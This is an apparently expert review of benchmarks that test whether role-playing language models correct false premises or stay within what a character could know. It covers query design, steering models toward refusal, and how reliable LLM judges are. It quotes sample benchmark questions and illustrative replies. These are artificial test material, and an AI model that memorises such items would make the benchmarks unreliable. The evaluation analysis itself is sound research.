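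The 20 cases without a false claim distort the test set's score. Suppose one model corrects half of the hidden false claims and another corrects 80%. Both handle the open claims correctly and reply sensibly when there is no false claim. If the judge fails only replies that accept something false, the models score 63% and 85%. If the judge requires a correction, both scores drop by 20 points, to 43% and 65%, because 20 of the messages contain nothing to correct. Under either rule, the scores differ by about 22 points, although the models' correction rates for hidden claims differ by 30 points.

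If the annotators' figures also hold for ERABAL's 500 test dialogues, about 100 of them lack the planned false claim. The effect on the published results is hard to work out because Tang and colleagues scored replies by having a judge guess which of four characters was speaking.

An early version of GPT-4, from March 2023, wrote these queries, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes. Testers can also remove mistakes by hand. Guo and colleagues read all 2,160 of their generated messages to make sure that each contained its false claim in the intended form.

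An automatic check might also work if the checking model receives the altered fact and only has to look for it in the message. The task is much harder when the model does not know which claim to look for. Guo and colleagues tried using GPT-4 to find hidden misinformation in real conversations, and its accuracy was below 3%. They estimated that one in 500 of those conversations was relevant.

### Queries with no definite right answer

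A fluent and relevant query may still be impossible to grade. In one of ERABAL's examples, the user describes a dinner at the town hall where an argument about land rights got out of hand, and says it was intriguing to see who would calm things down and who would "fan the flames". The user doesn't mention the character, who may or may not have been there.

A Mistral model replied that it had also attended the dinner, and Qwen-14B replied that it remembered the evening well. These could be false memories, or the models could be continuing a scene that the user had started. GPT-4 replied that people often reveal their true nature in a conflict, which contradicts nothing in the character's history but could have come from almost any character. A judge has little basis for preferring one of these replies when the user's message contains no factual error.

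In another example, the user remembers drinking a bottle of pop at a fancy event while everyone else had champagne. The character is evidently Mater, the tow truck from the film *Cars*. GPT-3.5 replied that it remembered the occasion too and placed it on a trip with Lightning, another character from the film. The user never said that Mater was there, so the reply does not show whether the model would correct a false claim about him, though a tester could reasonably object to the invented shared memory.

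The messages to one character, a psychological counsellor who supports men, make the false premise too obvious. The user repeatedly says that some people think men should hide their emotions, then asks for the counsellor's opinion, and the counsellor disagrees each time. Because the user attributes the view to other people and invites disagreement, the exchange is more like an interview than a test of whether the counsellor will accept a hidden premise.

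It can also be hard to tell what a character invented for the test should know. In one conversation, the user tells Shadowclaw, a cunning fox, about a bear guarding treasure in his forest, and Shadowclaw says he has heard of it. If his profile doesn't mention a bear, a grader can't tell from it whether he should know about one. Shadowclaw later names a rabbit as his greatest enemy, and the user starts asking about the rabbit. By then, the conversation is partly about facts the model may have made up, which an answer key written in advance would not include.

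The model may not have the facts that ERABAL alters, because GPT-4 took them from a long character description that is replaced by a brief one in the finished training data. A model can supply the missing facts about Shakespeare from what it learned in training, but it can't do so for a newly invented character, such as a fox.

In one of the complete dialogues from Tang and colleagues, the user asks Shakespeare about e-books, poetry written by AI and a device that connects brains to computers. Shakespeare has an opinion on each and never asks what they are, even after the user calls such technology "a far cry from the Elizabethan era". Under ERABAL's role-play prompt, the model must live in the character's world, so Shakespeare should be baffled. Some users may want Shakespeare's opinion anyway, as with Marilyn Monroe and current politics, so the judge needs to know which instruction the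 model received.

### Accepting or rejecting a query

A tester can catch most of these problems by checking each query before any model sees it:

- Write down the true fact, where the source states it, and the altered version. Reject the query if the source does not settle the matter.
- Show the message to someone who hasn't seen those notes and ask what it assumes about the character. If they don't mention the altered fact, reject the query. The compliment about the children should pass this check, while the story about the supermarket queue should not.
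- Reject the query if it mentions the true fact. If it asks directly whether the altered fact is true, use it only as an easier comparison question.
- Check that the character knows the truth at the moment of speaking. If the character would be puzzled instead of correcting the user, move the query to the questions about things beyond the character's knowledge.
- Check that the model has a way to know the truth, either from the prompt or because the character is famous enough.
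- Look for a second false claim in the message. Remove it, or a reply that corrects only one of them will be hard to mark.
- Write a reply that should pass and one that should fail. Reject the query if people who know the character disagree about them, or if a vague reply would be just as natural as either.
- In a longer conversation, reread the earlier turns to make sure that they have not revealed the fact or changed it.
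- Put queries about temperament and values in a separate set, and rate the replies on a scale.

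## Separating false claims from facts the character never learned

A single score for all boundary queries can hide large differences between them. Liu and colleagues' RoleRef benchmark has four types of boundary query and one type of ordinary question. GPT-4o averaged 1.73 out of 2 across the five types. It scored almost 2 when a user asked about another fictional world, but only 1.38 when the user asked about an event the character had missed. A developer who saw only the average would not know which problem to fix, and fixing one often does little for another.

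### Four types of conflict

RoleRef builds on TimeChara. The table shows its examples for Gandalf and the number of queries of each type.

| Type | Question | Suitable reply | Unsuitable reply | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | How did he feel when he first saw Frodo? | He describes the meeting | He has no memory of a Frodo | 11,838 |
| Another world | Why was Aunt Petunia dyeing Dudley's old clothes grey instead of buying new ones for Harry Potter? | He doesn't know what the user is talking about | He explains Petunia's motives | 16,455 |
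| Contradiction of the profile | How can the user become as omnipotent as he is? | He is not omnipotent | He lists the first steps | 2,177 |
| False event | How did he use invisibility spells to evade the Black Riders on the way to Weathertop? | He used no such spells | He describes the Riders closing in | 12,189 |
| Missed event | Was he there when Goldberry said farewell to Frodo? | He was not | He was there, in the shadows | 2,104 |

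For other-world questions, Liu and colleagues reused ordinary questions from other series, much as Ditto does. For contradictions of the profile, they split each profile into single facts and had GPT-4o write a query that conflicted with one of them. For the last two types, GPT-4o summarised the novels piece by piece, wrote queries from the summaries, and removed those that had no supporting evidence in the source. When the researchers checked 100 examples by hand, 96% had such evidence, and 93% of the accompanying model replies were suitable.

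All 11 models in the test scored lower on false and missed events than on the other types. These are some of the results:

| Model | Ordinary | Another world | Profile | False event | Missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.98 | 1.99 | 1.81 | 1.49 | 1.38 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.89 | 1.82 | 1.71 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.1, large version | 1.95 | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.87 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
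| Qwen2, 7B | 1.85 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Newer and larger models were not reliably better at missed events. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched GPT-4o, and Mistral's 7B model scored 1.26 while the larger Mixtral scored 0.92.

These scores from Liu and colleagues are average ratings, not rates of correct replies. GPT-4o rated replies from 0 to 2 on up to nine criteria. Only two of the criteria concern noticing a falsehood or refusing. The others include style, personality and relevance, so a reply that accepts a false event in a convincing Gandalf voice can still earn points.

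GPT-4o also wrote the queries, which may have helped it rank first. Liu and colleagues had three other LLM judges and five fans of the novels score replies from Llama-3-8B. On average, the judges ranked the four types of boundary query in the same order as the fans did, with missed events last. This agreement supports the ranking of the types but does not test GPT-4o's lead over other models.

### What the probes detected

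Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to where the contradicting information is found. They class other-world questions and contradictions of the profile as conflicts with contextual knowledge, and false and missed events as conflicts with parametric knowledge. On their account, models notice a conflict with the prompt more easily than a conflict with something they learned in training.

The question about omnipotence fits this account well. The one about Aunt Petunia fits less well, because the profile doesn't mention her and the model has to rely on its training to recognise her as someone from another book. That question is probably easy because every name in it is out of place.

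To look for the difference inside the models, Liu and colleagues trained probes like those in Bai and colleagues' study. Each probe took a model's internal activity after the model had processed a query and predicted whether the query was ordinary or conflicting. The training set had 200 ordinary questions, 200 about other worlds and 200 about false events. The test set had 50 queries of each of the five types, including two types of conflict absent from the training set. The probes detected conflicts with the prompt more accurately than conflicts with trained knowledge.

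The researchers also plotted the activity in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B using t-SNE, a method that turns data with thousands of dimensions into a flat picture. Each character formed a separate cluster, and characters from the same series lay near one another. Other-world questions and questions that contradicted the character's profile were visibly apart from ordinary questions, but most questions about false or missed events overlapped with the ordinary ones.

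Two of their examples show that some false events are harder to detect than others. When a user asked Gandalf how he had helped the Black Riders cross the Fords of Isen, the model's reply scornfully denied it. When the user asked whether he had recommended the Prancing Pony inn to Frodo, the reply confirmed it, although Tom Bombadil made that recommendation. Helping the Black Riders would go against Gandalf's values, but he could plausibly have recommended an inn, so detecting that error requires knowledge of the actual scene.

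The probe results have more than one explanation. A probe could identify other-world questions by their unfamiliar names alone, without detecting a conflict. A probe's low accuracy on false events does not prove that the model lacks the facts. Each false event is wrong for a different reason, so a probe trained on 200 of them may find no common pattern. The model might also retrieve the true version only while writing its reply.

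### Shifting the model towards refusal

Liu and colleagues then tried to make models decline more often by changing their internal activity directly, without any training. For each character, they paired conflicting queries with ordinary ones and recorded the activity, *h*, at every layer. They subtracted the ordinary activity from the conflicting activity in each pair and averaged the differences over all *N* pairs:

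*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*h*<sub>conflicting</sub> − *h*<sub>ordinary</sub>)

The direction *d* is associated with refusal. The method sets to zero any component of *d* that varied too much from pair to pair. For each new query, it measures the similarity between *d* and the model's activity, *h*. If the similarity is above a threshold, it replaces *h* with *h* + λ*d*, where λ sets the strength of the change.

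They compared this with training on RoleRef by full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters, and by LoRA, which trains a small set of added ones. The table shows scores averaged over four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Ordinary | Another world | Profile | False event | Missed event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.51 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.75 | 1.97 | 1.62 | 1.15 | 1.02 |
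| LoRA | 1.72 | 1.95 | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.15 |
| Editing internal activity | 1.86 | 1.94 | 1.66 | 1.15 | 1.07 |

The main advantage of editing is that it lowered the score for ordinary questions by only 0.01, compared with 0.12 for full fine-tuning and 0.15 for LoRA. Its gains on boundary queries were similar to those from training, though smaller than LoRA's on missed events.

Nearly all of the gain on other-world questions came from Qwen2-7B, which rose from 1.39 to 1.91. The other three models were already close to full marks and changed by no more than 0.02. Scores on false and missed events remained much lower, and the gap between false events and contradictions of the profile widened slightly.

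This may be because the method changes a query's activity only if that activity already resembles the refusal direction, and the false events that overlap with ordinary questions are the least likely to meet that condition. The character should also correct a false event, so refusal is not quite the right response.

The five fans scored only Llama-3-8B, and their scores rose less on the kinds of question it handled worst. Editing raised the score for contradictions of the profile from 1.62 to 1.78, but the score for false events rose only from 1.16 to 1.19, and the score for missed events stayed at 1.02. The score for ordinary questions fell from 1.94 to 1.92. The edited models did better than the trained ones in most comparisons on MT-Bench, a general conversation test, but Liu and colleagues give no MT-Bench scores for the unedited models, so it is unknown whether editing lowered them.

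### Two false versions of each memory

A second benchmark, RoleKE-Bench, sorts queries by whether the character could know the truth. Zhang, Nie and colleagues built it in *Revealing and Mitigating the Challenge of Detecting Character Knowledge Errors* (2024) because developers increasingly use language models to write the dialogues that train role-play models. If the model writing the dialogue fails to detect a false claim, the mistake goes into the training data.

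The dataset contains 55 true memories for each of the nine characters from the work of Shao and colleagues, 495 in all. GPT-4o turned passages from Wikipedia into short first-person statements, then wrote two false versions of each. In the first, it changed one detail to something the character could recognise as wrong. In the second, it added something the character could not have heard of, using two topics drawn at random from a list of 361 academic fields. It then turned both versions into yes-or-no questions.

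One of Newton's memories is that he received his BA from Cambridge in August 1665. The correctable version asks whether he received it there in August 1663, and the other asks whether he received it at Tsinghua, a Chinese university founded in 1911. Newton should correct the date in the first question and be puzzled by the name in the second.

Three graduate students with experience in data annotation checked the memories and the questions, and Zhang and colleagues kept only those that all three accepted. If one version of a question failed, they dropped both. Because the two versions concern the same character and fact, a difference between their scores is less likely to come from the choice of topic. Some questions are still debatable. Another of Newton's memories is that he is a mathematician, and the correctable version asks whether he is a naturalist, but Newton wrote about natural philosophy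 and could reasonably say yes.

The two versions also have different criteria for passing. For a correctable error, the reply must reject the false detail and give the true one. For an unfamiliar concept, the character must show confusion or curiosity, and a plain denial is not enough. In one example, a user asked Martin Luther King Jr. whether he was the son of Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language. Llama-3-8B, playing King, replied that he was not and correctly named his father. Zhang and colleagues count this as a failure because King did not wonder what Python was, though many users would probably accept the reply.

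### What GPT-4o caught

GPT-4o passed 44% of the correctable errors and 52% of the unfamiliar concepts, according to the judge, DeepSeek-V2, which Zhang and colleagues chose partly because GPT-4o had written the questions. The results by type of memory, in per cent, are less uniform:

| Memory | Pairs | Correctable error | Unfamiliar concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | 300 | 39.3 | 54.6 |
| Relationships | 56 | 43.5 | 69.1 |
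| Attitudes | 70 | 51.4 | 24.3 |
| Identity | 69 | 58.9 | 56.5 |
| All | 495 | 44.2 | 52.2 |

Unfamiliar concepts were easier to catch in questions about events and relationships, but much harder in questions about attitudes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking for an opinion leads the model to give one, as happened with Shakespeare and e-books in ERABAL.

Events make up 61% of the pairs, so they dominate the overall result. If the four types of memory counted equally, GPT-4o would score about 48% and 51%, and the gap would shrink from eight points to three. Other models had a larger gap. Llama-3-70B had the best score of any model on unfamiliar concepts, at 65%, but passed only 33% of the correctable errors.

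Models made specifically for role-play were weak at correcting errors. Baidu's ERNIE-Character passed 20% of the tests with correctable errors, compared with 32% for the general model ERNIE 4. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training for style damaged the models' use of knowledge. *SHARP* (2025), a study of hallucination in role-play models, similarly concludes that popular role-play training methods tend to obscure knowledge with style.

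### Averages that do not follow from their parts

Zhang and colleagues also tested two models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The averages they print for these models do not match the scores for the four types of memory. For correctable errors, DeepSeek-R1 scores 44.17, 42.56, 49.76 and 57.49, yet its printed average is 60.35, which is higher than any average of those four scores could be.

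The recalculated figures below weight each type by its number of pairs. The same calculation reproduces GPT-4o's averages exactly.

| Model | Correctable, printed | Correctable, recalculated | Unfamiliar, printed | Unfamiliar, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.35 | 46.6 | 55.68 | 54.0 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.15 | 43.1 | 61.97 | 60.1 |

Five of the other 19 models have the same problem, including two smaller reasoning models and three made for role-play. The table alone does not show whether the parts or the averages are wrong. If the parts are right, the reasoning models were about as good as GPT-4o at correcting errors, not 12 to 16 points better.

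The choice also affects the benchmark's main finding. All 21 models did worse on correctable errors than on unfamiliar concepts according to the recalculated averages, but the printed averages show DeepSeek-R1 doing better on correctable errors.

### Recollection and doubt

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to help three weaker models, including putting four worked examples in the prompt and retrieving text from the character's Wikipedia article. The table shows the percentage passed for correctable errors, then for unfamiliar concepts.

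| Method | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 23.8 / 25.3 | 27.0 / 58.2 | 14.8 / 30.2 |
| Examples | 26.3 / 61.4 | 28.1 / 79.0 | 20.2 / 62.0 |
| Retrieval | 47.1 / 28.5 | 49.5 / 66.1 | 46.1 / 41.0 |
| Examples and retrieval | 64.0 / 82.2 | 53.1 / 88.9 | 34.3 / 76.4 |
| Recollection and doubt | 74.1 / 85.9 | 64.9 / 91.3 | 62.6 / 81.4 |

These results are the best argument for labelling the two kinds of query separately. Examples raised GPT-3.5's score for unfamiliar concepts by 36 points but its score for correctable errors by less than three. Retrieval added 23 points for correctable errors and three for unfamiliar concepts. An example can show a model how to sound puzzled by any strange word, but it cannot supply the fact needed to correct a particular error, such as the name of Beethoven's violin teacher.

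Asking the model to reason step by step changed little, and in GPT-3.5 it slightly lowered both scores.

The last row is the researchers' own method, Self-Recollection and Self-Doubt. The model first writes a short account of who its character is. It then states three true memories related to the question, without answering it, and a program uses those memories to search the Wikipedia article. Next, the model writes a statement doubting the question. Finally, it replies to the question, with all of this material and the worked examples in its prompt.

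The recollection step changes what the program searches for. A search based on a question with a false premise tends to find text that resembles the premise. Zhang and colleagues show this by asking Beethoven whether he remembers Karl Amenda, a dear friend who taught him the violin and viola. Amenda was a friend but not his teacher. With only the basic prompt, Llama-3-8B agreed with the claim. With plain retrieval, it named another man, Ignaz Schuppanzigh. With recollection and doubt, it rejected the claim and named the right teacher, Franz Rovantini.

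Removing either step lowered Llama-3-8B's score for correctable errors, from 64.9% to 38.2% without the recollection step and to 41.8% without the doubt step. In a smaller test with only Beethoven and Julius Caesar, the full method raised GPT-4o's score from 44.5% to 83.6% on correctable errors and from 71.8% to 100% on unfamiliar concepts.

Some of the gain probably comes from the recollection prompt's warning to the model that the question may contain something incorrect or beyond its understanding. The basic prompt has no such warning. The benchmark also has no answerable questions as controls, so a model could do well on unfamiliar concepts by expressing doubt about every question.

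Zhang and colleagues also tested longer conversations, with up to three similar false questions before the one they scored. They report that earlier errors helped models notice the next one. That was true of Qwen2-7B with the basic prompt, but Llama-3-8B did worse in every longer conversation, falling from 58.2% to between 48.7% and 54.2% on unfamiliar concepts. The paper also overstates the benefit for Qwen2-7B on unfamiliar concepts. It gives the starting score as 22.49%, which is the model's average over both kinds of error, instead of 30.17%.

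### Why familiar claims slip through

Zhang and colleagues also plotted Llama-3-8B's internal activity, and their results were much like those of Liu and colleagues. Questions with a correctable error lay among the true questions, while those with an unfamiliar concept were easier to tell apart. The wording of the questions makes this plausible. The question about Amenda contains a real friend and two instruments that Beethoven really learned, and only the connection between them is false. In a question to King, the word "Python" is enough to show that something is wrong.

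A model can miss a connection like this because it lacks the fact or because it doesn't check. The tests with parts of the method removed suggest that both happen. Without retrieved text, GPT-3.5 passed on 26.3% of correctable errors when given only examples, and on 61.8% when the doubt step was added. Since a reply passes only if it gives the true fact, GPT-3.5 must have learned many of these facts in training and failed to use them. Adding the doubt step gained Llama-3-8B only ten points, so missing knowledge probably mattered more there.

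The form of the question may also matter. Every item in RoleKE-Bench is a yes-or-no question, and the one to Beethoven opens with "Do you remember", which makes it easier to say yes.

### Two labels for each query

The RoleRef benchmark sorts queries by where the model can find the contradiction, while RoleKE-Bench sorts similar queries by what the character can know.

| What is wrong with the query | RoleRef | RoleKE-Bench | What the character should do |
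|---|---|---|---|
| It concerns another fictional world | Conflict with the prompt | Unfamiliar concept | Be puzzled |
| It uses a concept from a later era | No separate type | Unfamiliar concept | Be puzzled |
| It contradicts the profile | Conflict with the prompt | Correctable error | Correct it |
| It describes a false event from the character's life | Conflict with training | Correctable error | Correct it |
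| It places the character at a real event they missed | Conflict with training | No separate type | Say they were not there |

Neither division is enough on its own. RoleRef groups the questions about Aunt Petunia and omnipotence together, although Gandalf should be puzzled by the first and correct the second. RoleKE-Bench would treat a false claim about omnipotence and one about invisibility spells alike, even though the profile contains the fact needed to correct only the first. A tester can avoid both problems by labeling each query with the response it calls for and with whether the model can find the needed fact in the prompt or only in its training.

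With the labels, evaluators can also correct for the mix of queries. Half of RoleRef's boundary queries are about other worlds, where GPT-4o scored 1.99. GPT-4o would average about 1.75 if every boundary query counted equally, but 1.67 if the four types did. Its per-query average would be higher still on a test set with a larger share of other-world queries.

Scores for similar labels are not comparable across the two benchmarks. GPT-4o's 1.99 for other worlds does not contradict its 52% for unfamiliar concepts, because the test conditions differed. RoleRef's prompt instructed models to refuse questions beyond the character's knowledge. RoleKE-Bench's basic prompt instructed the model to know everything the character knows, but did not forbid it to know more. RoleKE-Bench also placed the foreign concept inside a claim about the character's own life, and its judge marked replies as failures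 if they only denied the claim.

All of these results describe models released between 2023 and early 2025, and later tests with other designs had mixed results. Zhang, who did not work on RoleKE-Bench, found in 2026 that five of six proprietary models rarely revealed facts hidden from the character in a scene. But Han and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5, with multiple-choice questions and found that they were weak on other-world questions, which models had seemed to handle almost perfectly in RoleRef. Models that had recognised the limit of the character's knowledge were more likely to answer anyway when the question was about another world than when it was about a modern concept.

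## Scoring replies given in the character's own words

Two models can correct the same false premise in different words, so a program can't score their replies by matching text. Some testers avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions with a refusal option, or paired scenes that a simple rule can score. To score free conversation, a tester needs a definition of a right reply and a judge that can apply it. Published tests differ on both, and the same reply can pass one test and fail another.

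### What counts as right

The character should correct a false premise when they know the truth. The newly married character, for example, knows they have no children when a user mentions them. The correction should also sound like the character, so a joke about the user being a few years early would be acceptable.

A character should be puzzled by something it has never come across. This requirement can be strict enough to rule out saying that the thing belongs to a later era, since a character who can say that already knows too much about it. In RoleKE-Bench, for example, the judge's prompt from Zhang and colleagues gives "I don't know about A because A is beyond my era" as an example of a wrong reply.

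A character should decline to answer when it understands the question but has no way to know the answer. Hermione knows what a car is, so if a user asks how it felt to fly to Hogwarts in one, she can say she wasn't there and suggest asking Ron. A Roman who said Python was after his time would probably fail RoleKE-Bench's test but pass Ditto's, which requires only an in-character refusal with a reason.

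A disclaimer, such as "I'm an AI playing a character", is usually wrong in these tests, and ERABAL's role-play prompt forbids it. Outside a test, it can be the best reply, because staying in character could do harm if a user sincerely asks whether they are talking to a person or seems about to act on a character's medical advice. How a disclaimer should be scored depends on the instructions the model received.

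A reply can also neither accept nor correct a false premise. Ahn and colleagues sorted 199 of GPT-4 Turbo's wrong replies in TimeChara by type of mistake, and used the category "unclarified" for replies that did not address false information in the question. A tester has to decide in advance whether such replies fail.

### Guessing who is speaking

Lu and colleagues introduced a method with Ditto in which an LLM judge reads a reply and the profiles of four characters, then picks the character who seems to be speaking. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The method does not measure whether the reply is right. Tang and colleagues used it for ERABAL's boundary dialogues, with GPT-4 as the judge. Their prompt leaves out the user's message, so the judge doesn't see the false claim the character is replying to.

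The judge picked the right character for 44% of replies from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese open-weight model, and for 62% after ERABAL training. For Mistral 7B, the share rose from 45% to 61%. These gains could mean that the trained models corrected more false claims, or that they sounded more like their characters.

Another experiment by Tang and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They gave the GPT-4 model playing the character both the true fact and the false claim, and told it that the user's message contained the false one, but gave the judge none of this information. GPT-4's score rose only from 0.539 to 0.642.

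If the judge either recognises the character or guesses at random, it recognises the character in (score − 0.25) / 0.75 of the replies. On that assumption, the hint raised recognition from about 39% to 52%. Even with the hint, the judge picked the wrong character for more than a third of the replies, although a model told exactly what is false should correct nearly every false claim. ERABAL-trained Mistral, a much smaller model, scored almost as high without the hint as GPT-4 did with it.

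This suggests that the score mainly measures how recognisable a character is. In the example about drinking pop at a fancy event, GPT-4's reply as Mater begins with "Dad-gum!" and ends with "Git-R-Done!". A judge could identify him from those catchphrases, whatever the user had said. A correction can also help a judge identify the character, as when Einstein claims relativity as his own, but "No, that isn't true" could come from any character.

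The experiment isn't conclusive, because Tang and colleagues did not count how many false claims GPT-4 corrected with and without the hint. GPT-4 may have corrected many of them without it. About a fifth of ERABAL's boundary queries contain no false claim, so the hint could not have led to a correction in those. Tang and colleagues were testing whether a better prompt could replace training, and they dismissed the hint as a form of cheating because real users don't point out their own mistakes.

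They also had people judge a fifth of the replies from Ditto's own test set in place of GPT-4. The table shows the share of replies that each judge matched to the right character, and the share of questions beyond the character's knowledge that each judge thought the model had properly rejected.

| Model | Character, GPT-4 judging | Character, people judging | Rejection, GPT-4 judging | Rejection, people judging |
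|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| CharacterGLM | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Baichuan2-13B with full ERABAL training | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

ERABAL training improved character identification by 24 points when GPT-4 judged the replies but by only 12 when people did, partly because people already recognised most of the untrained model's characters. GPT-4 had also written the replies used in training, which may have made the trained model's characters easier for it to recognise.

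People scored all seven models three to ten points lower on rejection than GPT-4 did. The human sample was smaller, but the consistent direction suggests that GPT-4 was too lenient.

In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested judge models on identifying speakers. They collected 28,565 short exchanges from novels, Chinese screenplays and educational videos, and asked models to choose the speaker from four or five candidates. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time. Twenty students averaged 90.8% on a separate sample of exchanges that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong.

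The researchers made the cases hard on purpose by choosing similar characters as the wrong answers for the novels and screenplays, and by removing any exchange where another model gave the right speaker more than 50% confidence. A judge would therefore score above 68.8% on ordinary replies. The models are from 2025.

In one exchange, Harry wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and the other speaker tells him that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. The speaker is Ron, but a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione 75% and Ron 10%, citing the measured tone. Harry's thought about Ron isn't conclusive, since he could be talking to Hermione, but the model's explanation didn't mention it. Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges rely too much on style, which would make a convincing voice especially likely to mislead them.

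Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the judge models, but taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model made almost no difference. The role-play versions of ByteDance's Doubao models were worse judges than the general versions, so a model trained to play characters is not necessarily good at judging them.

### Giving the judge the answer

Ahn and colleagues tested whether TimeChara's labels helped the judge. They marked 300 of GPT-4 Turbo's replies by hand as right or wrong, then had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judge the same replies with and without the labels. Both models' verdicts matched the researchers' much more often with the labels.

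Without a label, the judge has to rely on its own recall of the plot. If it wrongly places the enchanted car in the first book, it will accept a reply in which first-year Harry describes the journey. A judge trained on text similar to the role-play model's may make the same mistakes as that model.

Ahn and colleagues also compared GPT-4's verdicts with those of outside annotators on 200 replies, one for each of 50 questions under four prompting methods. Two people marked each reply. They agreed with each other on 94% to 96% of replies, depending on the method, and their average scores were close to GPT-4's. People agreed less often about personality. When pairs of annotators checked 100 of the benchmark's model answers, they gave the same verdict on the character's knowledge 90% of the time, but chose the same personality rating on the seven-point scale only 32% of the time.

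The personality scores also show why a tester should score voice and knowledge separately. With plain retrieval, GPT-4 Turbo received its highest personality rating, 6.55 out of 7, but its lowest score on future events. Ahn and colleagues note that the judge seemed to rate characters higher when they disclosed information freely, whether or not they should have had it.

The judge needs a rule for applying the label, because the label alone does not settle every case. Under TimeChara's prompt, the judge should fail a reply that contradicts the label and pass any other. Read literally, this rule passes a reply that ignores the false claim in the question. But Ahn and colleagues told the people who checked the model answers that a reply should not skip over an error in the question. The judge may have applied the same standard because the label includes the true answer, but the prompt does not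 require it.

Ahn and colleagues also scored replies with AlignScore, a small trained model that compares each reply with a reference answer. They report that its results agree with the GPT-4 judge's. The same hints do score well on both measures, but the results differ for retrieval with a cut-off. For GPT-4o, that method raised the judge's average from 64.5% to 69.5%, while AlignScore fell from 26.8 to 24.3. The same happened with GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral. Comparing replies with a single reference works poorly for open conversation, where a good reply may share few details with the reference.

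### Choosing a different model as judge

Zhang and colleagues chose DeepSeek-V2 over GPT-4o to judge replies to the RoleKE-Bench questions. GPT-4o had written the questions, and they were concerned that it might show self-bias, the tendency of a model to favour its own output. DeepSeek-V2 was also much cheaper. To check their choice, they compared both models' verdicts with human verdicts on 200 replies, 50 for each type of memory. DeepSeek-V2's accuracy was close to 100%, and GPT-4o's was slightly lower.

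The difference is weak evidence of self-bias, though Zhang and colleagues take it as confirmation. A small gap on 200 replies could be due to chance, and most of the replies in the benchmark came from other models. To detect self-bias, they would need to show that GPT-4o was more lenient with its own replies than people were.

Using DeepSeek-V2 as the judge does not remove the problem either, because it was also one of the 21 models tested. By its own scoring, it passed only 33% of correctable errors and 54% of unfamiliar concepts, so the scoring was not obviously biased in its favour. A judge from a company with no model in the comparison would be safer.

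The prompts may be the more useful part of the design. They gave DeepSeek-V2 the true memory with each question and separate instructions for the two kinds of error, and they required it to explain its judgment before giving a verdict. With this help, it was mostly comparing a reply with a written answer, which is much easier than deciding from memory whether Newton would have said something.

### Evidence from 2026

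Later studies report mixed results for LLM judges, partly because they measure agreement in different ways. *From Facts to Insights* (2026) compared GPT-5.1's scores with those of two people on 200 queries to role-play models. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with theirs at 0.82 and 0.84, close to the 0.88 between the two people. This is encouraging, but correlation only shows that the scores rise and fall together, so a judge that scored every reply one point too high would still have a perfect correlation.

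In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026), three judges scored 100 replies in a task labelled RP, presumably role-play. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The verdict on a single reply therefore often depended on the judge, but the average of the three judges' scores ranked replies much as people did.

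High agreement can also be misleading when one model is clearly better. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare long role-play simulations and checked its preferences against the majority preference of three people. In one comparison, the majority preferred one model 95% of the time and Claude preferred it every time, so they agreed 95% of the time. A judge that always picked that model without reading the simulations would have reached the same agreement.

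Two studies outside role-play are also relevant. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave a judge written notes on what an AI agent should achieve, and the judge's verdicts agreed with human verdicts at kappas of 0.84 to 0.92. That supports the use of an answer key, though the researchers counted every case that people found ambiguous as agreement. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) tested two judges that run on a user's own hardware. Nine people scored the same 300 replies with an average correlation of 0.967, so human disagreement is unlikely to explain much of the difference between the judges' scores and theirs.

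For a boundary test, the most useful check is to measure two rates separately on replies that people have marked: how often the judge passes a good reply (*s*), and how often it passes a bad one (*f*). If the true share of good replies is *p*, the judge will report:

score = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the judge passes 95% of good replies (*s*) and 20% of bad ones (*f*). A model with 50% good replies scores 57.5%, and a model with 80% scores 80%, so the judge's errors shrink a 30-point difference to 22.5 points. A tester who knows both rates can estimate the true share of good replies as (score − *f*) / (*s* − *f*). The marked sample needs plenty of bad replies, including ones in a convincing voice, or the estimate of *f* will be unreliable.

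### Four replies to the newly married character

An example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the character is a gruff, newly married blacksmith with no children. The user compliments him on educating his children and asks for advice. For the four-way method, suppose also that the judge sees short profiles giving only each candidate's trade and temperament. The replies and marks below are this report's own illustrations, based on the wording of each method, not test results.

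| Reply | Four-way identification | TimeChara's rule | RoleKE-Bench's rule | Personality, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts: "Both my lads were at the forge by six. Iron taught them patience." | Right character | Fail | Fail | 6 |
| Corrects: "Children? We only wed last month. There's nobody to teach yet." | A guess | Pass | Pass | 5 |
| Breaks character: "I'm an AI, so I have no children to educate." | A guess | Pass | Fail | 1 |
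| Changes the subject: "Never mind schooling. Come and see my new anvil." | Right character | Pass | Fail | 6 |

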